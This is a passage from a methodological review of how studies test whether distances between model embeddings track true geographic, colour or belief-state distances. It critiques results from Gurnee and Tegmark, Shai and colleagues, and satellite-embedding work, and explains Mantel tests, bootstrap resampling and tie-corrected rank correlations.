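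In the navigation tasks, the true distance used by Hu and colleagues has a different weakness because it is the straight-line distance between two positions, which ignores walls. Two points on either side of a wall can be close together but many steps apart. Hu and colleagues mention other methods that train latent distances to reflect how easily one state can be reached from another.

Combining several objects in one distance can also hide a failure. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained LeWM on scenes with two balls, one that bounces around and one that the planner must steer to a target. The latent distances had a ρ of 0.25 when compared with the positions of both balls, 0.42 with the bouncing ball alone, and −0.01 with the steered ball alone. The planner succeeded in about 1% of attempts. After additional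 training to predict features of the balls' positions, ρ for the steered ball rose to 0.43 and the success rate rose to 92%.

The near-zero correlation shows that Euclidean distance gave the planner almost no information about the ball it was supposed to steer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the original encoder failed to capture that ball's position, but the correlation doesn't establish this, because by Proposition 4.1 a position can be perfectly decodable and still have almost no effect on distance.

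On Reacher, the same additional training raised success from 84.8% to 89.6%, but ρ stayed at about 0.01. For ordinary LeWM, Zhu and colleagues report a ρ of 0.010 on Reacher, while Hu and colleagues report 0.18. On Push-T and Two-Room, the two studies agree to within 0.01. The two Reacher values are not directly comparable because the gap could come from differences in the state variables or in the trained models.

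## What have studies of trained models found?

Much of the evidence that language models represent geography comes from linear probes rather than correlations between distances. The two kinds of evidence can differ widely. In the planning models, probes recovered positions accurately from embeddings whose distances were almost unrelated to the true ones. Studies have measured distance correlations directly for colours, simulated worlds, satellite images and spoken languages, but few are high, and the highest have complications.

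### Places and dates in language models

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of 3,527 cities from embeddings of their names. Each city had at least 100,000 inhabitants, and the embeddings came from word2vec, GPT-2, and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa. The average error was 2,500 to 5,000 km, which is accurate enough to identify a city's continent but not much more. This was still 36–67% lower than the error of probes trained on shuffled coordinates. Liétard et al. concluded that the models encode limited geographic information.

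One study compared the average cosine similarity of cities in the same country with that of cities in different countries, which was the closest it came to testing distances. The averages were 0.51 and 0.24 in word2vec, but 0.90 and 0.89 in GPT-2. GPT-2's distances could still be a good guide to geography, because its similarities are all high and a gap of 0.01 could be large compared with the variation among them. A rank correlation would have avoided this problem because it depends only on the order of the similarities.

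In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran 39,585 place names through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates from the hidden state at the last token of its name. Larger models gave much better predictions. In the largest model, the probes explained 91% of the variance in the coordinates of places not used in training (R² = 0.91). Probes explained 84% of the variance in the death years of historical figures, but only 36% in the coordinates of places within New York City.

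Gurnee and Tegmark also report Spearman correlations, but these compare predicted and true coordinates rather than distances between places. Latitude and longitude are compared separately, so each place contributes one data point per axis. A high ρ means that the probe puts the places in roughly the right order from south to north and from west to east.

Gurnee and Tegmark raise an objection to their own result. A model might have a separate direction for each country but no information about where the countries are. A probe could then weight each direction by that country's latitude and place every city at the centre of its country, so the map would come from the probe's training data. To test this, they removed one country at a time from that data and measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to a city's true location than the city itself. In the largest model, this share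 rose from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. They call this weak evidence that the model represents location explicitly, and note that features for larger or smaller regions could produce the same result.

Correlating latent distances would be useful here, because the model could not get the map from any training data. If a model had only equally strong, perpendicular directions for countries, all pairs of cities in different countries would be equally far apart. The Shepard diagram would show two horizontal bands, one for pairs in the same country and one for all other pairs.

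When Gurnee and Tegmark limited the probes to the few directions in which the embeddings varied most, ρ rose much faster than R² as they added directions. They suggest that the model represents space and time in its own coordinates, and that the probe needs the extra directions to convert these into degrees or years. But part of the gap arises because, for a least-squares fit, R² is the square of Pearson's r between predictions and true values, at least on the training data. An r of 0.7 gives an R² of only 0.49, so ρ would be well above R² even if the relationship were linear.

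Later studies have mostly refined the probes. *More than Correlation* (2023) trained some probes on DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo with a loss based on geographic distance, and takes their low errors as a sign that the models encode the geometry of the world in addition to latitude and longitude values. This is doubtful, since the loss itself teaches the probe about the geometry of the globe. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses Gurnee and Tegmark's data on 29,503 songs, books and films and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Its probe finds flexible functions of release date or location that a linear map can predict from the activations of Llama-2 7B. This allows the representation of time to be curved, as it is in GPT-2. However, the R² for each function doesn't measure how much that function contributes to the distances between embeddings.

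### Colour terms

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared all 153 pairs of 18 English colour terms. They took the true positions from a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. For each term, they averaged the CIELAB positions of the samples given that name. CIELAB is a colour space in which distances correspond to perceived differences.

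They measured the similarity of two embeddings by the Pearson correlation between their entries. They converted the colour distance d to a similarity with exp(−0.001d²), assuming that colours beyond a certain distance just look different. They then compared the two tables of similarities by Kendall's τ. The formula always falls as d grows, so it doesn't affect the order of the pairs. The assumption about distant colours therefore didn't affect τ, which depends only on that order, though it would have affected Pearson's r.

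With embeddings averaged over sentences from the web, BERT's best layer had a τ of 0.26, and the best layer of ELECTRA, a related model, had 0.25. Their averages over all layers were 0.20 and 0.19, respectively. FastText, an older method with one fixed vector per word, scored 0.23. RoBERTa's best layer reached 0.33 when the model processed the colour words on their own, but scores in this setting varied so much between layers that the best one is hard to interpret.

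If there are no ties, a τ of 0.26 means that 63% of the comparisons between pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. For jointly normal variables, it corresponds to a ρ of about 0.38. Abdou and colleagues found no significant correlation after shuffling the colours, so the agreement is probably not due to chance. They attribute the higher scores of colours such as violet to broad groupings. Violet was close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black, but the order within such groups was not consistently right. The result is stronger evidence for a rough grouping of colours than for a map of colour space.

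Linear regression gave much more favourable results. It explained up to 74–78% more of the variance in the colours' positions than a control with shuffled colours did. BERT-mini, a much smaller version of BERT, reached 73%, even though its best τ was only 0.08. Its embeddings therefore contained nearly as much linearly readable information about colour as those of the large version, but this information had much less effect on the similarities between them.

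### Belief states in simulated processes

For real colours and cities, there is some doubt about which distance counts as the true one. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, avoided much of this doubt by generating the training data themselves. They trained small transformers, the type of network used for most language models, to predict sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step.

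An observer who sees only the symbols can't be sure of the hidden state but can work out a probability for each one. These probabilities form the observer's belief state. Write them as a row η, and let $T^{(x)}$ be the table of probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another. After seeing x, the observer should update to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

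where **1** is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

One simple process emits 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. Before seeing any output, the observer gives each of the three states a probability of ⅓. After "10", the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. After "01", it must be the random one. The belief states in these three situations are (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first is 0.41 from the second and 0.82 from the third, and the second and third are 1.22 apart. A model that represented only its next prediction would represent all three situations identically, because 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next in each.

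Shai and colleagues studied a model trained on a process called Random–Random–XOR, which has 36 belief states and therefore 630 pairs of states. They fitted a linear map from the activations of all layers to the true belief states, then measured the Euclidean distances between the mapped positions. These distances had an R² of 0.95 with the distances between true belief states, but only 0.31 with the distances between next-symbol predictions. If R² is the square of Pearson's r here, the correlations are 0.97 and 0.56. The researchers conclude that the activations contain structure beyond the next-symbol predictions.

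This conclusion is sound, because no linear map could separate belief states that had identical activations. The R² of 0.95 is weaker evidence that the activations have the right geometry, because the researchers fitted the map to the true belief states before measuring distances. Thirty-six points in general position in 35 or more dimensions can be mapped linearly, with a constant added, onto any 36 targets. If the activations formed a tight cluster for each belief state, the regression could therefore reproduce the correct distances even if the clusters were arranged differently. One could check this by randomly reassigning the 36 belief states to the clusters and refitting the map. If R² stayed near 0.95, the fitting would explain the match.

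The same objection doesn't apply to their other main experiment, on a process called Mess3. Mess3 has three hidden states, but its belief states form a fractal with infinitely many points, far more than a map from the model's 64-dimensional activations could fit to arbitrary positions. A map fitted to 20% of the data reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent everything to the centre. However, distances between next-symbol predictions also correlated strongly with distances between the mapped positions. The experiment therefore gives better evidence of the geometry, but it can't show whether the activations represent beliefs or predictions.

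### A map learned from moving images

Gornet and Thomson (2023), in *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, measured distances in a model's latent space without first fitting a map to the true positions. They trained a network to predict the next image an agent would see as it walked through a Minecraft world of 40 by 65 units, with a cave, a forest, and a river with a bridge. The network received no coordinates. After training, they plotted the Euclidean distance between the latent vectors of images against the physical distance between the places where the agent saw them.

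They conclude that the latent distances recover the environment's spatial metric. But the curve they compare with the data is

$$\lVert z - z' \rVert = \alpha \log \lVert x - x' \rVert + \beta$$

where x and x′ are the physical positions, and α and β are constants. If this curve fits, the latent distances are in the right order but not in proportion. Going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much latent distance as going from 35 to 70. The formula also can't hold at very short range, because the logarithm falls without limit as the distance approaches zero. A high correlation with the fitted curve would support ordinal structure and a particular form of compression, not metric structure.

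Pearson's r with the plain distances might not reveal the compression, because distances spread evenly from zero to any maximum have a correlation of 0.87 with their logarithms.

The network learned from walks, so the river raises the same problem as the walls in the navigation tasks. If the network reflects walking distance, pairs on opposite sides of the river would lie above the curve even with an accurate model.

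### Satellite images

Embeddings of satellite images provide another test, because nearby places often look alike. In *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 284 European solar farms to hold land use constant. They compared embeddings from AlphaEarth, which describes each 10-metre square of land with 64 numbers, and from two versions of Tessera, which uses 128. As a control, they used the central pixel's values in a Sentinel-2 satellite image. They computed Spearman's ρ between cosine distance and distance along the Earth's surface across all 40,186 pairs of farms. They also trained regressions to predict each farm's position.

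| Input | ρ (95% interval) | Mean error in predicted position |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 0.751 (0.664–0.808) | 180 km |
| Tessera v1.1 | 0.424 (0.344–0.514) | 236 km |
| Tessera v1 | 0.386 (0.308–0.492) | 257 km |
| Sentinel-2 central pixel | 0.294 (0.179–0.443) | 392 km |

Random guessing within the range of the training farms gave an average error of 1,351 km. All the inputs therefore contain information about location, but error and ρ measure different things. Tessera v1.1 has a 40% lower error than the raw pixel, but its ρ is only 0.13 higher. AlphaEarth's error is only 24% lower than Tessera v1.1's, but its ρ is 0.33 higher. These two models seem to differ mainly in how strongly location affects the distances between embeddings, rather than in how much information about location the embeddings contain.

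The raw pixel's ρ of 0.294 shows how much correlation one can get from appearance alone. Tessera v1.1 is higher, but the intervals overlap.

AlphaEarth's correlation of 0.751 is weaker evidence of a map of Europe than it appears, because 231 of the 284 farms are in Spain and about 66% of the pairs therefore lie within Spain. If every pair of Spanish farms were closer together than every other pair, both on the map and in the embedding, ρ would be 0.67 even if the order within each of these two groups of pairs were random. The distances in the real groups overlap, since Spain borders Portugal and France, so country differences alone probably contribute less. Separate correlations within Spain and between countries would show how much of the 0.751 depends on the difference between the two groups.

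Zhang and colleagues similarly caution that the predictions may partly reflect patterns specific to a country or to the dataset, and they don't claim that the embeddings explicitly encode coordinates. When they left Spain out of the training data, the average error for Spanish farms with AlphaEarth ranged from 232 to 633 km, depending on the type of regression. For the two farms in Romania, no combination of embedding and regression did better than 884 km.

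Renninger (2026), in *AlphaEarth distinguishes cities but compresses urban variation*, studied the same model worldwide. Renninger represented each of 1,000 urban areas by the average direction of its AlphaEarth vectors and measured the angles between these directions. Leeds and Sheffield are 3.4° apart, Mexico City and Puebla 8.5°, and Mexico City and London 80.6°. The closest pairs are in the same country, but some other close groups cross national and continental borders. Among pairs of cities with similar populations, those on the same continent with the same type of climate were 52.4° apart on average, compared with 75.6° for those that shared neither. Together, continent and climate predicted 24% of the variation among cities' directions in countries held back for testing.

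These comparisons use categories rather than kilometres, so they don't show whether the angle between embeddings keeps rising with distance. It might level off, because AlphaEarth's training targets include climate, terrain and land cover. These usually change as one moves away from a city, but cities on different continents can have the same climate, so there is no clear reason why a greater distance between them should make their embeddings less alike.

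If the angle levels off, a worldwide test would probably give a lower ρ than a European one. The ρ of 0.751 comes from European farms, most of them in Spain, and shouldn't be used to predict how well the model orders distances between, say, Asia and South America.

### When r is near zero and ρ is not

*CLOSP* (Rege Cambrin, Vaiani and colleagues, 2025) reports both Pearson and Spearman correlations. The CLOSP model learns to match satellite images with text labels such as "water" or "burned area". A second version, GeoCLOSP, also learns to match each image with its coordinates, and this task accounts for half of its training loss. The researchers drew 10,000 random pairs of images, with no image in more than one pair, and compared the cosine distance between each pair's embeddings with the distance between their locations on the globe.

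For GeoCLOSP, Pearson's r was −0.04 and Spearman's ρ was 0.34. For the version of CLOSP with the same image network but no coordinates, r was −0.06 and ρ was 0.13. The researchers conclude that the coordinates gave the embeddings a moderate monotonic structure, but that the embeddings are still organised mainly by content.

The rise from 0.13 to 0.34 is good evidence that training with coordinates had an effect. But a ρ of 0.34 is too low to say that the order of the distances was preserved, so the gap between r and ρ isn't a case of saturation, where the order survives but the proportions don't. If the ranks are related as for jointly normal variables, about 62% of the comparisons between distances are in the right order, compared with 50% for an embedding with no geographic information.

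The gap could also arise without a curved relationship. About 88% of the images come from a European collection, and the rest are from flood, fire and earthquake collections that extend beyond Europe. Roughly 23% of random pairs include at least one of these disaster images. The images in such a pair can be extremely far apart, and a few very long distances can dominate r.

A small example shows how strong this effect can be. If nine pairs have true distances of 1 to 9 and matching latent distances, r and ρ are both 1. Adding a tenth pair with a true distance of 100 and a latent distance of 5, the average of the other nine, lowers Pearson's r to 0.09 but ρ only to 0.85. The distances of the first nine pairs are still perfectly proportional. Repeating the calculation for GeoCLOSP on pairs within Europe would show whether something similar is happening.

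The p-values don't help to choose between these explanations. Rege Cambrin and colleagues report p < 0.01 for every coefficient, including the r of −0.04, because 10,000 pairs are enough to detect even a negligible correlation.

### Spoken languages and a single outlier

Outliers also strongly affected some results in *Neighbors and relatives* (Törö, Suni and Šimko, 2025), which compared how languages sound with where people speak them. The researchers extracted embeddings of recordings from a speech model trained to identify languages, then applied a linear transformation that separates languages as clearly as possible. They averaged the transformed embeddings for each language and measured the cosine distances between these averages. For geographic distance, they used one central point per language.

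Across 102 languages, Pearson's r between embedding distance and geographic distance was 0.41. Embedding distance correlated better with differences in basic vocabulary (0.48), which also correlated with geographic distance (0.36). After removing the linear effect of vocabulary, the partial correlation between embedding distance and geographic distance is about 0.29. For pairs of languages from different families, where vocabulary hardly mattered, r was 0.31. Geography therefore appears to have a modest relationship with how languages sound that common ancestry doesn't fully explain. Törö and colleagues attribute part of this relationship to contact between neighbouring languages.

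Results within language families varied much more. For eight Germanic languages, r was 0.30, but it rose to 0.72 when the researchers left out Afrikaans. Afrikaans is closely related to the others but spoken far away, and it appears in seven of the 28 pairs. For seven Uralic languages, r was 0.90, the highest value in the study. The researchers suggest that this is because the languages come from three geographically separate groups. Distances between groups can produce a high r even if the distances within groups are poorly ordered, and 21 pairs give little information about the order within groups.

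Representing each language by a single point also creates errors. Hindi and Urdu had the smallest embedding distance of any pair, and people speak them in overlapping areas, but their central points are some distance apart. The embedding probably reflects the real geography better than the distance between central points used as ground truth.

### The results side by side

In the table below, only the study by Rege Cambrin and colleagues reports both r and ρ for the same distances. None of these values tests whether the latent distances are proportional to the true ones.

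| Study | Items | What was compared | Result | Both r and ρ for distances? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liétard and colleagues | 3,527 cities | Predicted and true positions | Average error 2,500–5,000 km | No |
| Gurnee and Tegmark | 39,585 places | Predicted and true coordinates | R² = 0.91 | No |
| Abdou and colleagues | 18 colour terms | Embedding similarity and colour similarity | τ = 0.26 for BERT's best layer | No |
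| Shai and colleagues | 36 belief states | Euclidean distances after a fitted linear map, and true Euclidean distances | R² = 0.95 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 284 solar farms | Cosine and surface distance | ρ = 0.751 for AlphaEarth, 0.424 for Tessera v1.1 | No |
| Renninger | 948 cities, each matched with others of similar population | Average angle between cities that share continent and climate, and between cities that share neither | 52.4° and 75.6° | No |
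| Rege Cambrin and colleagues | 10,000 image pairs | Cosine and surface distance | r = −0.04, ρ = 0.34 for GeoCLOSP | Yes |
| Törö and colleagues | 102 languages | Cosine distance after a fitted transformation, and geographic distance | r = 0.41 | No |

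## How sure can one be when every item appears in many pairs?

With 50 cities, a distance correlation compares 1,225 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each city appears in 49 of them. If one city has an odd embedding for some irrelevant reason, 49 latent distances are off together. Statistics software usually treats every pair as a new observation, so for an r of 0.1 it would print a p-value of about 0.0005. This means that unrelated quantities would produce a correlation at least this strong about once in 2,000 tries if all 1,225 observations were independent.

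The size of the error depends on how much some items are remote from everything else. Fit each distance as a constant plus one contribution from each of its two items, and let f be the share of the variance that this fit explains, with $f_x$ for the true distances and $f_y$ for the latent ones. If one shuffles n embeddings among the items at random, r averages zero and its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = \frac{f_x f_y}{n-1} + \frac{(1-f_x)(1-f_y)}{n(n-3)/2}$$

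The second term shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but the first shrinks only with growth in the number of items. The value of f is about 0.2 for towns spread evenly along a road, about 0.47 for a bell-shaped cloud of points on a flat map, and close to 0.5 for such a cloud in a space with many dimensions.

For 50 cities with an f of 0.2 in both lists, r = 0.1 has a p-value of about 0.007. With an f of 0.5 in both, the p-value is about 0.17, as if there were only 190 pairs. Both figures assume that the shuffled correlations are roughly normal. But items evenly spaced around a ring all have the same average distance to the others, so f is zero and the usual formula gives a p-value that is about right, or even too large.

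Tan (2026) reports a typical case in *GeoFidelity-Bench*, which tests image generators against real street photographs from 25 cities. An appendix compares the cities' photographs with each other. Over the 300 pairs of cities, visual and geographic distance had a ρ of 0.180, with p = 0.0018. Tan doesn't explain how the p-value was computed, but the formula for 300 independent pairs gives 0.0017 to 0.0018 for any ρ that rounds to 0.180. If f, now calculated from the ranks, were 0.2 in both lists, the p-value would be about 0.004. If f were 0.5, it would be about 0.09. Tan calls the relationship weak and allows for dependence elsewhere in the paper. For example, the intervals for text-alignment scores come from resampling street blocks, keeping all six generators' results for a block together.

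### Shuffling the labels

The usual remedy is the Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel published in 1967. According to Guillot (2012), in *On the simple and partial Mantel tests with spatial data*, he wanted to detect subtle clustering of diseases such as leukaemia in space and time. Applied to embeddings, it works like this:

1. Compute r or ρ between the two distance matrices.
2. Shuffle the item labels of one matrix, moving its rows and columns together. Paris might receive all of Tokyo's latent distances, for example.
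3. Compute the coefficient again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, often 999, and count how often the shuffled coefficient is at least as high as the real one.

With B shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

Shuffling the individual distances would defeat the purpose, because it would break up the groups of distances that share an item.

The four-place road has only 24 possible labellings, so we can check them all. When the embedding is perfect, only the original labelling gives r = 1, so p is 1/24, or 0.042, the lowest possible with four items. When the model swaps A and B, r is 0.93, and the formula for six independent pairs gives p = 0.008. But two of the 24 labellings have an r at least that high, so the Mantel test gives p = 0.083.

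A low p-value is weak evidence about what the embedding represents. Schütt and colleagues call a test against chance a low bar. Correlations between distance matrices tend to be positive even when the representations are very different, because physically very similar items tend to be similar in every representation.

### When both sides vary smoothly over space

The Mantel test assumes that any item could equally well have had any other item's embedding. This assumption is doubtful for places, since neighbouring towns tend to share weather, prices and dialect, a pattern called spatial autocorrelation. Shuffling the labels removes this pattern, so the shuffled data are not a fair comparison for the real data.

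Suppose many towns lie along a road, and two unrelated embeddings each take an independent random step in D dimensions from one town to the next. In both embeddings, squared distances tend to grow with distance along the road, so the two sets of squared distances correlate at roughly D/(D + 4.4). This is 0.19 for one dimension, 0.69 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred. With many dimensions, a Mantel test would almost always find the correlation significant, although neither embedding contains any information about the other's steps.

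A partial Mantel test removes the linear effect of a third distance matrix, such as geographic distance. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (Guillot and Rousset, 2012) found that this doesn't solve the problem, because the bias stays close to that of the simple test. In the abstract, Guillot and Rousset advise against Mantel tests whenever both variables may be autocorrelated. So a partial Mantel test would be a poor way to decide whether languages spoken near each other sound more alike than their shared vocabulary predicts.

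*Testing the Mantel statistic with a spatially-constrained permutation procedure* (Crabot, Clappe and colleagues, 2019) confirmed the problem in simulations with unrelated variables at 225 locations. Without autocorrelation, the simple test gave false positives about 5% of the time, as it should. The rate rose with stronger autocorrelation. The bias also grew with the number of variables, as in the random-step example, and shrank with the number of locations.

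They solve this by randomising the data while preserving its smoothness. They split each variable into wave-like patterns across the map, from broad to fine, then build random variables that contain the same amount of each pattern but are otherwise unrelated to the original. Comparing the real correlation with correlations from these variables corrected the false-positive rate in all the scenarios they tried. They also subtract the average of the randomised correlations from the real one, to remove the part that smoothness alone would produce. The method requires choosing which locations count as neighbours.

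Other critics object to how researchers use the Mantel test more than to the test itself. The Molecular Ecologist's *Should we use Mantel tests in molecular ecology?* (2015) reports that Legendre and colleagues consider it suitable for hypotheses about dissimilarities themselves, but recommend other methods when spatial relationships are involved. The textbook chapter *Mantel test* relays similar advice. Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023) note in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association* that low statistical power is another common complaint.

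Whether latent distances follow kilometres is a question about distances, so it meets Legendre's first condition. An embedding that varies smoothly across the map has real geographic structure, so a significant result isn't a false positive. However, the test can't show whether that structure comes from location itself or from something like climate. The random-step problem is more serious when researchers compare latent distances with travel times, climate differences or another model's embeddings, because the two may have nothing in common except that both vary smoothly across the map.

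### Resampling items instead of pairs

The Mantel test gives a p-value but not a margin of error. A bootstrap can provide one by repeatedly resampling the existing sample to estimate how much a result would vary in new samples. Nili and colleagues resample the stimuli, and the same approach works for cities. One draws 50 cities at random from the 50, allowing repeats, computes the coefficient for the pairs among them, and does this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. Resampling pairs instead of cities would make the interval too narrow, for the same reason that the usual p-value is too low.

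When a city is drawn twice, it is paired with itself, which accounts for about 25 of the 1,225 pairs in each resample. Schütt and colleagues leave these pairs out, as one does with the diagonal of a distance matrix. In their simulations, the bootstrap accurately estimated the variation between samples of items when there were 40 or more items, and overestimated it when there were fewer.

The interval describes how the result might change with other cities of the same kind. Sometimes a test already includes every item of its kind, as in a study of all five fingers' movements that Schütt and colleagues mention, or a test with all twelve months. The remaining question is then usually whether another training run would give the same result.

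To generalise to both new items and new training runs, one can adapt the two-factor bootstrap that Schütt and colleagues developed for items and experimental subjects, with runs in place of subjects. Simply resampling both at once counts the noise, including any interaction between runs and items, three times. They correct this by combining three bootstrap variances:

$$\sigma^2 \approx 2\,(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{runs}} + \hat\sigma^2_{\text{items}}) - \hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

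Suppose the choice of items contributes a variance of 0.0016, the choice of run 0.0004, and noise 0.0005. Resampling only items gives 0.0021, resampling only runs gives 0.0009, and resampling both gives 0.0035. The formula gives 2 × (0.0021 + 0.0009) − 0.0035 = 0.0025, the correct total. With only a few runs, one also needs correction factors such as N/(N − 1), which is 1.5 for three runs.

Accounting for variation between runs but not between items can be much worse than using the naive version. When Schütt and colleagues drew the items at random from a larger pool, tests that accounted only for differences between subjects had false-positive rates of up to 60%, and adding subjects increased the rate. Similarly, training 40 models and testing them all on the same 50 cities would make a result look more certain without showing that it holds for other cities.

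If items come in clusters, one can resample whole clusters. Zhang and colleagues resampled spatial blocks of solar farms to get intervals. For p-values, they shuffled the locations of whole blocks, keeping each farm's position within its block. Their interval for AlphaEarth's ρ is about 15 times as wide as it would be for 40,186 independent pairs. Using blocks accounts for dependence between close neighbours, but not for smooth variation across a whole continent.

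One can also avoid the problem by using each item only once, as Rege Cambrin and colleagues did with 10,000 pairs of satellite images. This is practical for huge collections, but 50 cities would give only 25 pairs.

### Ties

Many hypotheses about an embedding predict equal distances for some pairs. For example, a model might represent only which country a city is in, so that all pairs within a country are equally close and all other pairs are equally far apart. Ordinary Spearman correlation and Kendall's τ<sub>B</sub> tend to favour such hypotheses.

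Suppose A, B and C on the four-place road are in one country and D is in another. A model's latent distances, from shortest to longest, are A–C, A–B, B–C, C–D, B–D and A–D. By distance along the road, A–C should come third instead of first, but 13 of the 15 comparisons between distances are right. The rule that places in the same country are closer together than places in different countries covers only nine of these comparisons, and all nine are right.

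| Coefficient | Kilometres | Country rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Spearman's ρ | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Kendall's τ<sub>B</sub> | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub> | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Expected Spearman, ρ<sub>a</sub> | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The ordinary coefficients give the country rule an advantage because their denominators shrink when there are ties, so the six comparisons it leaves tied lower its score only a little. Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub> always divides by the total number of comparisons, 15 here. A tie therefore scores zero, the average score of a random guess.

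The expected Spearman correlation does the same for ranks. It is the average ρ one would get by breaking ties at random. There is no need to simulate this, because the average is

$$\rho_a = \frac{12 \sum_k (R_k - \bar R)(S_k - \bar S)}{m^3 - m}$$

where $R_k$ and $S_k$ are the two ranks of pair k, with ties sharing their average rank, and m is the number of pairs. Schütt and colleagues now prefer it to τ<sub>A</sub> because it is faster to compute. Nili and colleagues warn that Matlab's own Kendall function calculates τ<sub>B</sub>.

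If the true distances are tied, as when distance is the number of moves in a board game, neither τ<sub>A</sub> nor ρ<sub>a</sub> can reach 1. One should then compare the result with the highest value the ties allow.

### Errors that distances share

If a word's embedding is an average over a few sentences, an unlucky choice of sentences shifts all of that word's distances. An ordinary correlation treats these shifts as separate errors. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that this isn't systematically wrong, but makes it harder to identify the better of two models. They propose whitening, which weights the distances by the inverse of V, the table of covariances between their errors. For two lists of distances x and y, the whitened cosine similarity is

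$$\frac{x^\top V^{-1} y}{\sqrt{(x^\top V^{-1} x)(y^\top V^{-1} y)}}$$

Subtracting each list's mean first gives the whitened Pearson correlation.

If every item has the same amount of independent noise, and the noise is large compared with the real distances, the errors in two squared distances have a correlation of 0.25 when they share an item and zero otherwise. For 50 items, whitening with this V gives differences between the items' average distances 1/25 of the weight of the remaining pattern. The lower weight makes sense for noisy data, because an error in one item mostly changes that item's average distance. For embeddings without noise, the lower weight can discard useful information, such as whether the model places Honolulu far from everywhere else.

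In tests on mouse brain recordings, Schütt and colleagues found that whitening helped on average but not for every brain area. Whitening doesn't replace resampling, because it changes the coefficient rather than its margin of error.

### How noise affects r, ρ and the gap between them

Noise unrelated to the real distances lowers r by a predictable amount. If 80% of the variance in the latent distances is real and the rest is noise, r is multiplied by √0.8, so a correlation of 0.95 becomes 0.85. Spearman's ρ has no simple rule like this, because the effect of noise depends on how close together the distances are.

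In the saturating example, r was 0.79 and ρ was 1, but the four longest latent distances lay between 1.38 and 1.41. Adding 0.02 to A–C and C–D and subtracting 0.02 from A–D lowers ρ to 0.60 but r only to 0.72. The difference r − ρ changes from −0.21 to 0.12. Someone who saw only the noisy result might conclude that the model preserves proportions better than order, when the opposite is true.

A noise ceiling estimates how high a coefficient could go if the hypothesis were correct. Schütt and colleagues calculate it from several subjects, and training runs can again take their place. One first standardises each run's list of distances for Pearson's r, or converts it to ranks for Spearman's ρ. The average correlation between each run and the mean of all runs is an upper bound on the ceiling, and the average correlation between each run and the mean of the other runs is a lower bound.

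If five runs all correlate with one another at 0.8, the ceiling for r lies between 0.87 and 0.92. An average correlation of 0.88 with kilometres would then be about as high as possible for any hypothesis. An average of 0.6 would mean that the runs share structure that kilometres don't explain. That structure could just be saturation, since a distortion that appears in every run isn't noise.

The ceilings for r and ρ can differ, and so can their sampling errors, so a gap between the two coefficients needs its own interval. The bootstrap over items can provide one. Each resample gives a difference between r and ρ, both calculated from the same pairs, and the middle 95% of these differences is the interval.

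Separate intervals for r and ρ aren't enough to judge whether the two differ, because the estimates usually rise and fall together. If each has a standard error of 0.05 and their correlation across resamples is 0.9, the standard error of r − ρ is only 0.022. Treating them as independent would give 0.071, so a real gap of 0.1 would look like chance.

Plotting all the bootstrap differences can also show why the 95% interval is wide, which the interval alone can't. In a sample of 50 cities, any one city is missing from about 36% of resamples. If r depends mostly on a single remote city, the interval will be wide and the plot will often have two humps, one for resamples with that city and one for those without it.

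## Does a high correlation show that the model has an internal map?

A high correlation between latent and true distances, even a precisely measured one, does not by itself show that a model has an internal map. An internal map is an arrangement of embeddings that mirrors the true positions and that the model uses to compute its outputs. Inferring one from a high r or ρ therefore involves three claims: the latent distances agree with the true ones, the embeddings represent where the items are, and the model relies on those positions. The coefficients test only the first claim. The second can be false because things other than position can produce similar distances. The third can be false even if the first two are true, because later layers may not use information that earlier layers contain.

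A similar problem arises in neuroscience. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) calls comparisons between systems perhaps the most powerful use of representational similarity analysis, but notes that these comparisons do not mainly address what would establish that a brain represents a particular feature.

### Coarse grouping

For example, places A, B, C and D might lie at kilometres 0, 1, 20 and 23 along a road, and an embedding might record only whether a place is in the first pair or the second. The latent distance is then 0 for A–B and C–D, and 1 for the other four pairs. Pearson's r between the latent and true distances is 0.99 and Spearman's ρ is 0.83, although the embedding doesn't distinguish A from B or C from D. Breaking the ties at random lowers ρ to 0.69 on average, but r stays at 0.99.

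Continents produce the same pattern, because oceans separate them. Countries can produce it even without gaps between them. Suppose many towns lie evenly along a road through countries of equal length, and the embedding puts every town at the centre of its country. Then r is 0.99 with ten countries, 0.94 with five and 0.85 with three. This embedding maps the countries but contains no information about where a town lies within its country.

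Categories can explain a lot in other fields too. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models in Explaining Object Similarity Judgments* found that deep networks were no better than category-based models at predicting how similar people find two objects.

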